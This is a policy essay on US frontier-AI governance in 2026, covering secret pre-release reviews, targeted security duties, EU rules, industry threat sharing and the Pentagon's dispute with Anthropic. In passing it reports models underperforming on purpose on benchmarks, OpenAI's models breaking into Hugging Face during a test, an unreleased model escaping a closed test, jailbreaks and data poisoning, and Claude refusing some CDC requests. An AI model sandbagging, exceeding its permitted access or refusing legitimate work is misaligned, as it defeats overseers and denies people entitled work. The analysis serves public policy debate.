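Officials completed the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Several officials, rather than a single office, would take part in the review. Models with openly released weights are exempt.

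That exemption fits badly with the weapons comparison, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but can't recall weights that anyone has downloaded. By contrast, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists stronger safeguards for irreversible release and a power to stop dangerous models among the gaps in the UK's AI rules.

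Only part of the American secrecy comes from classification. The order classifies the hacking benchmark and the threshold for covered models. The framework itself is not classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but a White House official told the outlet that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The list of trusted partners is also unpublished. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, which models the framework covered, who had seen it and whether it allowed models to be shared with foreign governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the text under the Freedom of Information Act, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

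Formally, a developer can release a model without anyone's approval. Congress has passed no licensing law for AI, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. But that clause limits only what officials can do under the order, not the government's powers under other laws.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to apply export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Adam Conner, argues that no single step created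 a licensing regime but that together they amount to one. The Center is a left-leaning think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already called the voluntary program a preapproval regime in practice.

The evidence supports them for the leading closed models. According to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*, OpenAI complied two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, but objected to such government control over access becoming normal practice. A developer that ignored a request to wait would break no licensing rule, but it would have to assume that the Commerce Department might act against its model too. Smaller developers and those that publish their weights still seem free to release when they like.

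The present arrangement is a poor version of what advocates of licensing want. It gives the government much of a regulator's power without the written criteria, deadline and right of appeal that normally come with a license. Conner warns that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. There is no public evidence that officials have done so in these reviews, but because the framework is secret, outsiders would have difficulty finding out if they did.

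### Control by degrees

Some writers expect the government to end up controlling frontier developers without ever deciding to. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a widely read 2024 essay that the United States would draw the leading developers into a national project, and suggested it might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The same year, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the think tank Convergence Analysis described a similar process they called "soft nationalization," in which the government adds one form of influence after another while the companies keep their shareholders and names.

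A military contract may start the process. Classified work requires a facility clearance, and to get one, a company must have its senior managers vetted and reduce any foreign influence over its ownership. Engineers on the project need clearances too, which gives the government a say in who does the company's most sensitive work. If a developer then asks the NSA to help it reach level five, officials will learn how its networks are built and will have reasons to object to changes. Each step is voluntary and may be sensible by itself, but withdrawing gets harder as the company organizes itself around the work.

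The national laboratories offer another route. The Energy Department owns 17 of them, and contractors run nearly all. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, where scientists from the three nuclear weapons laboratories could use it. Anthropic worked with the department's nuclear security agency on a tool that detects when users ask a chatbot for help with nuclear weapons. The company couldn't easily have built this alone, because the law makes most knowledge of weapons design secret. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for the Genesis Mission, a program that uses AI to speed up scientific research.

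These partnerships give the laboratories experience with frontier models, and some legislators want to build on it by giving the Energy Department authority over developers. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, reported by FedScoop in 2025, would create a testing program at the department and require developers to submit information about their products. It would also direct the department to develop options, including possible nationalization, in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. The bill has not become law.

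The forecast of gradual control is partly right so far, but the strongest pressure has come from the government's control over model releases, which the contracting account doesn't emphasize. The Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work, according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*. That is a small sum for companies of this size, and a developer could give it up more easily than permission to sell its newest model to the public. The administration's case-by-case interventions in June, which Axios' *AI+ Government* described as a "shadow AI policy", gave the government more influence within a month than the laboratory agreements had in over a year.

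The companies can also influence the government. The law and policy site Just Security argues that the June order could empower both the companies and the White House. A developer that helps choose the trusted partners and advises on the tests gains influence over federal policy. State capture of a developer is a danger for its users, but the public may also have to worry that a government dependent on three or four companies will hesitate to discipline them.

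### Cost, secrecy, incumbents and staff

Strict control would be expensive, though nobody knows how expensive. It would also slow work, since engineers on isolated networks can't freely use outside tools and restrictions on copying weights delay legitimate experiments. Stratfor warns that limits on release could help Chinese rivals. IAPS puts Chinese developers about seven to eight months behind the American frontier, so a 30-day review would use up at most about a seventh of that lead. Review delays need not add up across models if developers keep training while officials test. Supporters can add that a successful theft would give away the whole lead. These are good arguments for review, but they don't settle whether level-five security is worth the cost. IAPS sensibly proposes a small trial of secure systems for running models to find out what they cost.

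Secrecy is easier to justify for the tests than for the rules. If the government published its hacking benchmark, developers could train their models to score well or deliberately underperform on it, and attackers would learn what officials were worried about. Publishing the length of the review, the grounds for delaying a model or the qualifications of a trusted partner carries neither risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners while the benchmarks stay classified. Without published criteria, Conner argues, an administration could, for example, give one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model and refuse the other's.

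Secret rules also favor companies that have already read them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the White House meeting accepted the arrangement while much of the industry could not see it. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) adds that the preview largely left out open-source developers and that a coalition of left and right wants the text published. Companies that hope to catch up need to know what rules they will face when they do. The usual defense, that the burden falls on a few rich companies and exempts everyone else, is fair for startups with modest models but overlooks this need. Publishing the thresholds would solve most of this problem, but it would not remove the fixed costs of examiners, secure buildings and vetted staff, which the largest developers can bear most easily.

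Large companies' support for regulation should be read with their competitive interests in mind. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require frontier developers to secure their systems. Both proposals may be sincere, but Microsoft and OpenAI would find it easier to comply with them than a new competitor would.

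The objection about staff is the hardest to answer. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, found that staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's supposedly independent AI testing center, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the center's scientists answer to political staff, their findings on a model's safety may depend on whether those staff are on good terms with its maker. Under the June order, the NSA's director helps set the threshold for covered models and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the government can catch a mistake.

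The Federation of American Scientists proposes using assessors from federally funded research centers such as MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff under Pentagon contracts, which keeps the extra cost manageable. They also take no money from the developers they would assess, so they are more independent of the companies than of the government, which pays them and would still make the final decision.

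Examiners stationed inside the companies would learn more than any outside assessor, but bank supervision shows that finding problems isn't enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had spotted weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. An AI examiner would need the authority to require fixes, and a company would need somewhere to appeal if the examiner were wrong or acting under political orders. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. This is the most convincing reply to the objection about staff, because a judge could overrule the officials.

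## The case for targeted duties without a designation

Congress could require developers to report the theft of their model weights without creating a critical infrastructure sector. Supporters of this middle position want a short list of security duties for frontier developers and better ways for them to warn each other and the government. They argue that designation adds little because it carries no obligations of its own. It may also lead to excessive duties, because Congress can later attach requirements designed with pipelines or banks in mind. A few written duties would give officials fewer chances to pressure a company than resident examiners or pre-release reviews would.

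### Covering the company instead of the model

Without a designated sector, the law must specify in some other way whom the duties bind. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose covering companies based on their spending. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and Congress could instead count only spending on computing power. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

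The usual alternative is to regulate models above a certain size. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Its performance came from newer training methods and extra computing time spent on each answer, neither of which the threshold measured. Regulators would also have to decide whether failed training runs count toward the total, and companies would have an incentive to stay just under the threshold.

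Laws on particular uses of AI can reach much further than legislators intend. A 2025 Texas bill might have required a small firm that advertised a job on social media to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm affects who sees the advertisement.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI developer's model likewise depends on how well the company guards it, updates it and watches the staff who work on it. Rules for companies can therefore cover activities that rules for models miss:

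- protecting a secret training method that a foreign government could steal and use to build its own models
- vetting employees who could sabotage safety systems
- using a powerful model inside the company without releasing it
- abolishing an internal safeguard without telling anyone

The same approach makes disclosure simpler. A developer would report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, so nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one. Its duties could also include publishing an up-to-date model spec, a document describing how its models should behave. An inspector could check that the document exists and is current without judging its contents. This is one of the few proposals that could help address political slant without giving the state control over content, since readers could compare a chatbot's answers with the company's stated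 rules. Publishing a spec would not reveal slant that the developer had failed to notice.

Companies might try to avoid coverage by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labor law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and with so few companies involved, evasion would be easy to spot. A harder problem is that the trigger doesn't cover dangerous models built cheaply. A company that copies a frontier model through mass querying may spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier.

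Spending is also a poor measure of a company's influence on public opinion. An AI search service that runs on other companies' models could have millions of users and almost no research budget, so the law would not cover it even if its answers relied heavily on foreign state media. The spending trigger suits duties to protect weights much better than defenses against propaganda.

The proposal specifies who is covered but not how strict the rules should be. The possible rules range from simple disclosure to the licenses, inspections and security clearances required of nuclear power plants. The middle position therefore depends on Congress choosing rules at the modest end and keeping them there.

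### A label that covers almost everything

*Critical Risks*, an early 2024 essay from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, argues that the infrastructure label is too broad to be a good basis for rules. Federal documents on the chemicals sector cover cosmetics, perfumes and vehicle paint. The commercial facilities sector includes casinos, hotels and office buildings. By the government's figures, three of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors account for more than half of the American economy.

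The breadth made sense for the original purpose. After the attacks of September 2001, officials wanted as many industries as possible to exchange warnings, and including a perfume maker did little harm. The breadth causes problems when Congress uses the same list to decide who must obey a rule, as it did in 2022 with the incident reporting law, CIRCIA. A later Senate bill on AI also used the 2001 definition. Its sponsors meant it to be narrow, but the essay argues that it could have covered driverless taxis and factory automation. Regulators would have to set their own priorities, and companies would not know whether the rules applied to them.

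The essay concerns AI used inside infrastructure and does not consider whether to designate developers. Its reasoning still supports part of the middle position, since a statute that names its targets directly is clearer than one that relies on a sprawling category. But supporters of designation can also draw on the essay. If the sector system works best for exchanging information, then adding developers to it for that purpose uses it as its designers intended. The objection is therefore much stronger against designation as a route to binding rules than against designation as a way into the exchange of warnings.

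### What companies and government share now

Developers already have some ways to exchange warnings outside the sector system, but the most ambitious, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, has been slow to appear. Several industries have such centers, which collect reports of attacks from members and circulate the useful details. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for one for AI in July 2025 and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the White House cyber director's office.

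The planned AI information-sharing center would distribute intelligence about threats to AI security across the infrastructure sectors, so it would benefit hospitals and utilities that use AI as well as developers. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a CISA official could give no completion date and described an "ongoing policy dialogue". The center does not appear to have publicly launched since.

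Some of the delay may reflect doubt about whether a new center is necessary. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own center, argues for using the existing ones in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit, gave Congress the same advice in June, saying that building on trusted relationships is faster than starting from scratch (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Both organizations run existing channels and have an interest in the outcome, but more than a year of slow progress on the new center supports their argument.

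The Forum runs the most developed channel among the developers themselves. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what they may exchange:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and data poisoning
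- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it
- dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve their defenses or plan their response to an attack. In a February update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum said members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used them to improve their models. It plans to bring in other developers and build channels to governments. Nvidia and SpaceX, which signed September's accord with the White House, are not members.

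Outsiders can't verify much of this. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an AI safety forum, points out that the agreement is not public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a member that withholds information faces any penalty.

The government's main contribution concerns distillation, the copying of models through mass querying. The White House science office's April 2026 memorandum on the subject, NSTM-4, blames organizations based mainly in China. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, described the use of tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The memo commits the administration to telling American developers who is behind the attempts and what tactics they use, helping developers coordinate with each other,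 and working with them on best practices.

These promises of help impose no duties on developers. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a House bill that would go further. It would set up a confidential channel for developers to report to the government, require a public list of attackers and authorize sanctions against them. A committee approved the bill the day before the memo, but it still had to pass both chambers.

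Two later initiatives address related risks. A June presidential memorandum told the Pentagon and the NSA to develop protocols with "willing private-sector companies" against the theft or copying of frontier models, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. In July the White House announced a group in which developers and essential services share information about software flaws that AI systems find, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group protects banks and hospitals from attackers who use AI, but does not address attacks on the models.

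None of these channels clearly covers propaganda aimed at models. The Forum's agreement comes closest, because its list includes data poisoning and attempts to manipulate a model. A member that found a foreign agency planting hidden instructions in web pages could certainly report it. It is less clear whether a member could report an ordinary article on a state news site, since the article contains nothing hidden and the Forum's documents do not mention propaganda. NSTM-4 warns that a copied model may lose the safeguards that keep it politically neutral, but this concerns the output of foreign copies. The memo offers no help to an American developer whose own model has absorbed a foreign government's account of a war.

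Adding propaganda to the Forum's list would be simple in principle. Members could exchange the addresses of sites that a government secretly runs, along with evidence of the government's role. An agreement among the largest developers to exclude those sites would be riskier, because competitors who jointly exclude a publisher may face an antitrust complaint, and some publishers would deny that they are propaganda outlets. Members could avoid most of that problem by exchanging evidence and letting each company decide for itself which sites to exclude.

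### The European Union's duties for powerful models

European law already imposes binding duties on developers without treating them as infrastructure. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can add other models based on criteria such as how many business users they have.

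Developers of these models must test them, including by simulating attacks, and assess and reduce the risks they pose to the public. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the authorities. In the United States, by contrast, the White House's review framework had no public standard for reporting incidents as of September, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

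A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Signatories promise to send a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, and within two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, but it must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

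The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, restrict the model's sale and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale before August 2025 into compliance. Because the enforcement powers are only four months old, the European example is better evidence that a legislature can write such duties than that the duties improve security.

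The wording of targeted duties matters, as American state law shows. The law California enacted in September 2025 combines a computing threshold with a revenue test, much like the hybrid triggers that Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a sensible intermediate step. But the law treats stolen weights as a reportable incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a model and the developer might not have to report it to the state. Axios points out that state laws also fail to cover events like the one in July, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

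The European Act may have the same gap. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer whose unreleased model escapes from a closed test could argue that the exemption applies, while regulators could answer that the test stopped being closed when the model reached someone else's computers.

Europe's rules also show that a law can reach speech without using the infrastructure label. The Act's preamble counts harm to democratic processes and the spread of false content among systemic risks, and the code of practice requires signatories to assess "harmful manipulation". Under these headings, regulators could sensibly ask whether criminals can use a model to run a mass persuasion campaign, but they could also press a developer about its model's answers on elections or migration. An American version would need to list the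 covered incidents and protections narrowly and leave out general language about democracy or falsehood.

Europe's general cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive of 2022, works more like the American sector system, but with binding duties. Medium and large organizations in listed sectors must manage their security risks and send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. The lists include cloud services, data centers, search engines and social networks, but not AI developers as such. Google, Microsoft and Amazon fall under the directive through their cloud businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic might too, because it defines cloud computing broadly enough that a model offered over the internet could qualify. Their coverage would then depend on how they deliver the model, and the directive would still do little about slanted training data.

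### When telling the truth helps a rival

The main weakness of the middle position is that it relies on companies to tell each other things they would rather hide. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if members expect a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive loss.

Companies' incentive to share information voluntarily depends on what the information is. Someone who finds a jailbreak for one chatbot will probably try it on the others, so each company benefits from hearing about it, and admitting to the problem does a company little harm because its rivals have it too. But a company that discloses the theft of its model weights may lose customers, investors and government contracts to its rivals, and the disclosure can't bring the weights back. Voluntary exchange therefore works worst for the events the government most needs to know about. The Forum's reported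 successes are consistent with this, since they mostly involve weaknesses that members have in common.

Propaganda falls somewhere between them. A developer loses little by sharing a list of suspicious websites, but it may not want the embarrassment of revealing how often its own model has repeated their claims. The list is useful without that figure, so a channel could work with the list alone, although researchers would then have to measure the websites' effect on the model from outside the company.

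Legal uncertainty adds to the reluctance. In April, developers were still sharing only limited information about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed, according to a Bloomberg report cited in a Just Security article. The article argues that a narrow exchange of security information would probably be lawful, but that cautious company lawyers will slow it down until the government confirms this. The government gave a similar assurance in 2014, when the two federal antitrust agencies declared that competitors could legitimately share cybersecurity information. Congress wrote the principle into law the next year.

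That 2015 law, which also protects companies from some lawsuits over sharing, is due to lapse on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). ANCHOR-CI, the new partnership council, doesn't replace that protection. If Congress lets the law expire, companies will have less legal protection for sharing just as the White House is asking them to share more. Renewing it, with wording that plainly covers attacks on AI models, would be the easiest improvement available and needs no designation.

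Legal protection removes one reason for companies to stay silent about incidents, but it doesn't give them a reason to report, so Congress would have to require reports of stolen weights and tampering with training data. The administration has so far relied on pressure. In October the Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). September's accord with the industry remains nonbinding, although its signatories agreed in December on deadlines for its main goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). A developer that hid a theft would break a promise and might lose the administration's goodwill, but it would not violate any federal rule written for AI developers.

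Aviation combines compulsory and voluntary reporting. American airlines must report accidents to federal investigators, while pilots and mechanics can report near misses in confidence to a NASA program that has no power to punish them. Regulators generally waive penalties for honest mistakes that people report promptly. A similar system for AI would require developers to report stolen weights and corrupted training runs in confidence, and leave jailbreaks, suspicious websites and failed attacks to a voluntary channel. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a similar separation because companies will share less if joining a discussion can trigger a legal duty to report.

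Who receives the reports would matter as much as the deadline. NASA can promise confidentiality because it neither licenses nor prosecutes pilots. The Super Intelligence Force has one subcommittee for incident reporting and another for law enforcement, according to EconoTimes, and officials in the same administration influence when a developer may release its next model. Developers therefore have good reason to report as little as the rules allow. Congress could send the reports to an office with no role in approving models or awarding contracts, and forbid it to share a company's name with officials who have such a role, except in a criminal investigation.

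## The case for keeping the state at a distance

People who want to keep the state at a distance doubt that the government could keep an office that collects incident reports separate from its other work. Even if the office had no say over models or contracts, it would still belong to the government that buys AI, controls its export and resents criticism. These critics accept that foreign governments try to influence chatbots, but argue that the developer's own government has more leverage over the people who train the model and has views of its own to spread. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had secretly used fake social media accounts to discredit China's Covid vaccine in the Philippines.

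People who ask a chatbot about a war involving the United States want an answer that neither side has shaped. A developer can credibly promise one only if it can refuse its own government and stay in business. Opponents of formal security ties think these ties make refusal harder every year, because the company comes to depend on contracts and clearances, officials gain access to its training and its users' data, and informal requests become hard to turn down. They also think foreign customers will eventually notice the company's loss of independence. Anthropic refused the government in 2026, and both sides of the debate over security ties now cite what happened.

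### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An August 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, sets out the undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. National security users had their own version, Claude Gov. Its usage policy allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the military asked the model to do.

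In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its usage limits with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In public, the two sides largely agreed on what the military should not do but disagreed about whether a supplier could forbid it.

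The Pentagon also had a practical worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the talks, later said that Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception, an arrangement few commanders would accept during an operation.

On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later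 Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation and barred any company that did business with the military from dealing commercially with Anthropic.

Agencies with no military role, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Veterans Affairs, complied within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The Pentagon completed the formal designation on 3 March, and its only analysis was a four-page memo by Michael. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April, while the designation was in dispute, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, and news reports said the NSA had begun using it.

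### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two supply chain laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on almost every claim. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

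The law in Lin's case, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found no reason to think Anthropic would. Michael had warned in a memo that the company could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic has no access to a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and the model stays fixed until the Pentagon tests and installs a new one.

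The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend the parallel designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court supervision of military AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its opinions on AI regulation. The majority also concluded that the company had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to object.

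The wording of the two laws explains part of the split. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which governed the Washington case, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the definition does not mention an adversary. But the courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Katsas cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. According to Lin, the dispute consisted of a question from an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

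The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them, even though Lin rejected the wider boycott. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), a post on the unsigned news site Bot Mutiny that links to the petition. The case was still open in mid-November. In the Lawfare article *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

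### When shaping a model counts as a security risk

The appeals court's reasoning could affect every developer that sells to the government. Katsas pointed out that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had sometimes stopped the model from doing what government users asked. In the best-known incident, the ordinary commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

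The majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as arranging, operating or controlling something skillfully, so a company's motives did not matter. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court, calls this a troubling precedent for contractors. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce terms that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

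Every frontier developer can shape its models' behavior, because it can't make the product without post-training. If that ability is enough to justify exclusion, any developer that limits how its models are used is at risk, and officials can choose which ones to exclude.

This also matters for defending models against propaganda. Correcting a slant that a model picked up in pretraining requires the same kind of influence that the court accepted as a security risk. On this reasoning, a company that corrected its model in a way the administration disliked could lose its federal customers. It would not have to change the public version, because the ruling concerns government purchases and gives officials no power to dictate answers.

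The majority is right that a buyer may care whether software works without caring why it fails. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But that concern is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin noted the Pentagon was free to do. The security label adds a public accusation and can shut the company out of other contractors' work, and both effects make it useful as a threat.

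### Contracts and clearances

Federal contracts give the government leverage beyond their dollar value. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, yet the company estimated that the full ban would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of that loss would have come through private companies. Contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the government, and many began looking for ways to remove it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

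Clearances make developers more dependent on the government, since a company that falls out with the agency that cleared it loses the benefit of a long vetting process, which took 18 months in Anthropic's case. Designation would bring developers into regular contact with agencies that also award contracts, and a company that wants a contract has a reason to be agreeable in council meetings.

Anthropic's experience also shows that a large developer can resist. It refused, sued, and in November completed a record-setting initial public offering. The government argued that the company's revenue growth in April and June showed the label had done it little harm. Lin gave this little weight because her order had blocked the ban by then. A smaller company without Anthropic's lawyers or customers might have signed before a judge could act.

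### Access to training

A government could get close to a developer's training by helping to secure its networks, by testing models before release or by ordering special versions. Any of these might be harmless. Before a new Claude model goes onto Pentagon systems, the department and outside cloud companies test it on prompts that resemble real tasks. Anthropic answers questions but doesn't run the tests, and the testers don't train the model. This boundary is workable because the government checks its own copy and the developer decides how to make the model.

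The boundary would fail if the officials who secure or test a model also pressed for changes to the public version. Conner sees this danger in secret reviews before release. Developers would find that pressure hard to resist if the same agency controlled their clearance.

Among the known cases, Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act came closest to government control over how a model is trained. The two limits were only contract terms, so such an order would at first have changed only the contract. But if Claude itself had refused a task, Anthropic would have had to retrain it to comply, and the government would have been using a law for speeding up factory orders to change a model's post-training. Whether the act allows that is untested.

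### User data and the industry's critics

People tell chatbots about their health, legal troubles and politics, so a developer's records reveal more about its users than those of most infrastructure companies. In the *American Prospect*, Boguslaw predicts that officials would use designation to monitor the industry's critics, and that AI companies and federal law enforcement would exchange more information about US citizens. He grants that recent outages in banking and aviation, which reportedly followed rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found, may seem to support the case for protection.

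Supporters describe designation as a way to get federal security help. They can add that it would not require a developer to hand over anyone's conversations, and that companies can already share information without it. The 2015 information-sharing law lets any company give the government evidence of cyberattacks, even where privacy laws would otherwise forbid it, as long as the company first removes personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

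The supporters are right on the legal point, and Boguslaw's prediction rests on anonymous sources. But his concern depends on whom officials regard as a threat, not on a new legal power, and the administration has begun to describe opposition to AI as foreign interference. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, an article in his independent newsletter, reports that in September Trump posted claims blaming such opposition on a conspiracy traced to China. Two days after the first of these posts, the Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals, including at public demonstrations, must notify the government or risk prosecution. The warning named no particular protests, and Klippenstein infers the link to AI critics from the timing.

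If officials hold that view, a channel for sharing warnings about foreign influence could easily carry the names of protesters. There is a precedent in the energy industry. After the protests against the Dakota Access pipeline, Oklahoma in 2017 and Louisiana in 2018 raised the penalties for trespassing at critical infrastructure, including pipelines. Those state laws have their own lists of covered facilities, so a federal designation for AI wouldn't trigger them, but it would give legislators an obvious model for data centers.

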